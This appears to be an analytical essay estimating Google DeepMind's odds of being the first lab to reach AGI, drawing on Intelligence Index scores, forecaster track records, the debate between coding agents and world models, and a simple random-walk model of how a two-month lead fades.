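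Both groups were partly right. The first model in the family, Gemini 4 Argon, did not top the Intelligence Index, but Gemini 4 Carbon did in late October. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it scored 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Carbon came first on four of the nine tests. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 at programming, as the sceptics would have expected, and trailed models from Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot in knowledge work.

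### Is Google back among the leaders?

In the interview, published on 30 November, Kavukcuoglu said Google was back in the leading group. He also said he was 100% sure it would set the standard for frontier AI, according to Segye Ilbo's *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*.

The table tests this using scores from the current version of the Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra's score is from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others are from Hindustan Times' mid-November article *Google's Gemini Hydrogen is a considerable leap for lighter, workhorse AI models*.

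| Model | Lab | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google DeepMind | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 50 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 49 |

Google was clearly in the leading group of three labs, ten points ahead of Meta but five points behind Fable 5.2. These scores predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which improved slightly on Carbon. Google was much further behind on the expert tasks of GDPx.

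Google's climb from tenth place to first is also partly due to a change in the tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on the Intelligence Index, but Astra is eight points ahead on the current version. A change that can separate two tied models by eight points could easily have produced Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 is surely much better than the Flash models Google was selling in September, but its exact rank depends on which tests the index uses.

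The lag in months is just as uncertain. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 passed Carbon's score on 9 November, so Google was about a month behind in early December. On the ECI, Gemini 4 seems never to have passed GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, implying a lag of at least three months. Two months is a reasonable middle estimate.

Kavukcuoglu credited the recovery to self-improvement, meaning that Google's models increasingly help to develop their successors. He also told Morris that nothing had changed overnight, and that bets the lab had made six or seven months earlier were now succeeding. Google has released new models quickly, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lighter model, outscored the flagship Argon within weeks of Argon's release. But Google has published nothing comparable to METR's study of Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from AI and how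 much from a large training run. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also declined to give user numbers for Neon, the new model he was most excited about.

### Coding agents or world models

How much Google's weakness in coding matters depends on what it takes to reach AGI. One view is that coding agents will lead to AGI by automating AI research, including finding any new architecture or training method that labs need.

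There are early examples of such automation. Alberto Romero, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, cites OpenAI's statement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The researcher Andrej Karpathy found that agents could make his code about 10% more efficient without his help, then joined an Anthropic team that is teaching Claude to improve the first and largest stage of training. In May, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be improving itself without human help by 2028.

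The other view is that a system also needs a model of the world. A world model predicts what will happen after an action in a given scene, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall and probably break. An agent with a good world model can try thousands of actions in simulation and learn from the results. Supporters argue that text describes the physical world too incompletely to teach a system to make these predictions, and that planning requires predicting consequences.

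The argument about world models is a good one for robots but weaker for the definitions of AGI that matter here. DeepMind's levels, by Morris and colleagues, leave out physical tasks, so a system could reach "Competent AGI" without being able to pick up a cup. GPT-6 Astra also learned the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI is not known for a separate world model. World models would matter more under a standard that requires strong perception and planning, and still more under one that includes physical work.

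Romero argued in July 2026 that Hassabis considered automating research with coding agents the wrong approach, and was already steering Google out of that race and towards world models. Romero called this "informed speculation" and said there was no official confirmation.

Hassabis's own statements are more moderate:

- In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory. They also could not invent scientific hypotheses. A program could play Go at world-champion level, he said, but could it have invented Go?
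- In May 2026 he told Axios that he had grown more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. He said that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on self-improvement, and described the current stage as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive.

Neither statement rejects coding agents, and the second includes Google among the labs pursuing them. Brin has been pushing resources towards self-improvement. Google also held back Gemini 3.5 Pro over weak coding results, which it would have had less reason to do if it had deliberately given up on coding. Scarce chips and too many project leaders are enough to explain the delay.

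Romero may still be right about what interests Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged in November that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on frontier language models. But Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, so Hassabis's interests are weaker evidence of Google's strategy than they would have been in July.

The two routes give DeepMind quite different odds under the ten-faculty standard. If coding agents are enough, Anthropic and OpenAI start with better agents and more experience in using them, and DeepMind's chance is perhaps 15–20%. If world models are essential, DeepMind has worked on simulation, robotics and video for longer, and its chance might be 35–45%. It would not be much higher, because rivals with excellent coding agents could use them to build world models quickly. With a 70% weight on the coding route and the middle of each range, the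 overall chance is:

0.7 × 17.5% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 24%

The 70% for the coding route is a judgement based on how much language models have already learned without an explicit simulator. A reader who gave that route 50% would put Google DeepMind's chance of being first at about 29%.

### What forecasters have said

Most AGI forecasts predict a date but not which lab will be first. Hassabis said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, or between January 2028 and January 2030. In May 2026 he broadly expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. The late end of his range has barely moved, while the early end has slipped by about a year. He gave no probability of DeepMind being first in either interview.

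FutureSearch did pick a lab. Early in 2026, its forecaster, who had spent years predicting outcomes at Google, ranked five companies on five criteria. The last column replaces FutureSearch's compute ranks with ranks based on Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average | Average with Epoch's compute order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
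| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

Google had the best average rank. But the forecaster considered talent and research automation more important, and predicted that Anthropic would be first at the end of 2026, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. Counting those two criteria double puts Anthropic ahead, with an average rank of 2.1 to Google's 2.3. Google's lead in the unweighted average depended on compute ranks that now look wrong, because they put OpenAI second to last, while Epoch estimates that it had the most compute. With Epoch's order, the three leading labs tie exactly in the unweighted average.

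Betting markets also cover individual companies, but on a much easier question. Polymarket, for example, has run markets on which company has the best AI model at the end of a given month, and has settled them using Arena's leaderboard. Such a market would pay out even if every model were far from AGI. It also depends on the ratings on a single day, so a clever new model released a day late would not affect the result. A market settled by the Intelligence Index would have paid out on Google at the end of October and on Anthropic at the end of November.

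Even a leaderboard forecast can depend on the exact wording of the question. In August, FutureSearch assessed Gemini 4's chances on the Intelligence Index, where Google's best models were then about 15 points behind the leaders. It noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both launched in first place. This history was a better guide than the gap. But the question "Will Gemini 4 launch in first place?" would have resolved as no if only Argon counted, and as yes if Carbon did.

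Questions about which lab will reach AGI first are even harder to settle. If a company's own announcement were enough, someone could have argued in September that OpenAI was first, citing its president's statement about GPT-6 Astra. The question would still be open if the standard were full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. The best-known Metaculus question has detailed conditions, but it is about when the first weakly general AI will appear, not who will build it.

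The table scores the forecasts that have a bearing on DeepMind.

| Forecast | Made | What settles it | Result by 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lab will reach AGI in 2025 (Hassabis) | January 2025 | Any system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Right |
| AGI in three to five years (Hassabis) | January 2025 | The same | Open until January 2030 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro will come out in June (Google) | May 2026 | Its release | Wrong |
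| DeepMind's chances are back to zero (SemiAnalysis) | August 2026 | Whether Google catches up | Wrong on the Intelligence Index within three months |
| Anthropic will be first at the end of 2026 (FutureSearch) | Early 2026 | The forecaster's view of overall quality | Open, but likely to be right |

SemiAnalysis mistakenly inferred a permanent decline from a few bad months, although Google had already recovered from a similar position in November 2025. Forecasters impressed by Gemini 4 could easily make the opposite mistake of treating a short-term gain as permanent.

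### How quickly a two-month lead fades

A simple calculation shows how much a lag of about two months should matter. It is an illustration, and its assumptions are much tidier than the real competition. Suppose lab A is two months ahead of lab B, and the gap then changes at random, with no tendency to grow or shrink. The typical change is one month after one month, two months after four, and √t months after t months, because random moves partly cancel out. The probability that A is still ahead is then:

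P(A ahead) = Φ(2 / √t)

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. This gives Φ(0.82), or about 79%, after six months and Φ(0.41), or about 66%, after 24 months. The lead matters a lot if the first proto-AGI arrives next summer and much less if it takes until the end of 2028.

These are the chances of being ahead on a particular day. A lab can lose the lead several times and still be ahead when the first proto-AGI is built, so A's chance of having stayed ahead the whole time is lower. After t months it is 2Φ(2/√t) − 1, which is 59% after six months and 32% after 24.

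A rate of one month per square root of a month may be slightly too low for Google. Google went from first place on the ECI in late November 2025 to more than five months behind in early September, whereas the formula gives a typical change of about three months over that period. If the gap changed one and a half times as fast, the leader's chance after 24 months would fall from 66% to 61%.

DeepMind is the follower here, so the next table gives B's chances and changes one assumption at a time.

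| Situation | B ahead after 6 months | B ahead after 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rival, two months ahead | 21% | 34% |
| Two rivals, each two months ahead | 9% | 19% |
| One rival whose lead grows by 0.1 months every month | 14% | 18% |
| One rival, with the true starting gap uncertain by three months | 30% | 36% |

A second rival lowers B's chance the most over six months, because B has to be lucky against both rivals. The calculation for this row assumes all three labs' progress varies independently and by the same amount. Even if all three started level, B's chance would be only a third.

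If a lead grows by a tenth of a month every month, the expected gap widens by 2.4 months over two years. Research automation could cause such growth if Anthropic or OpenAI kept benefiting from it more than Google did. Google could also reverse the trend, as Kavukcuoglu says it is already doing.

Unreleased models make the starting gap uncertain. In the last row, the two-month gap is a central estimate with a standard error of three months, so B may already be ahead or may be much further behind than it looks. This kind of uncertainty always raises the apparent follower's chance of being first, but it doesn't mean DeepMind has a secret lead.

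### Two definitions, two ranges

Today's best models are arguably close to "Competent AGI", the level of the median skilled adult. If historians decide that one of the autumn's models had already met that standard, it was more likely to be Fable 5.2 or one of OpenAI's models than Gemini 4. If reaching the standard takes another six months, the relevant figure in the table is 9%, for a follower with two rivals. Uncertainty about internal models and Google's tendency to take the lead with a new generation both raise this estimate. A 10–20% chance that Google DeepMind will be first seems fair.

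Hassabis's dates suggest that a system above the human median in all ten faculties, the stricter definition, is three or four years away. In the three-lab calculation, a follower two months behind has a 19% chance of being first after two years and a 23% chance after four. DeepMind's experience with perception and simulation and Gemini 4's low hallucination rate should both help more under this standard. But Google may keep falling behind in research automation, and a lab outside the top three may win. The two-route calculation gave 24%, and 20–30% is a reasonable range around these figures.

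Both ranges are for building the system first. DeepMind's chance of releasing it first is probably a little lower, since Reuters reports that bureaucracy slows Google's releases. Both estimates should rise if a Gemini model leads the ECI by several points and matches Claude at programming, and fall if Google cancels another flagship. Under the stricter definition, Anthropic and OpenAI together have about a two-thirds chance of being first. Meta, SpaceXAI, Chinese labs and companies not yet founded together have perhaps a one-in-ten chance.
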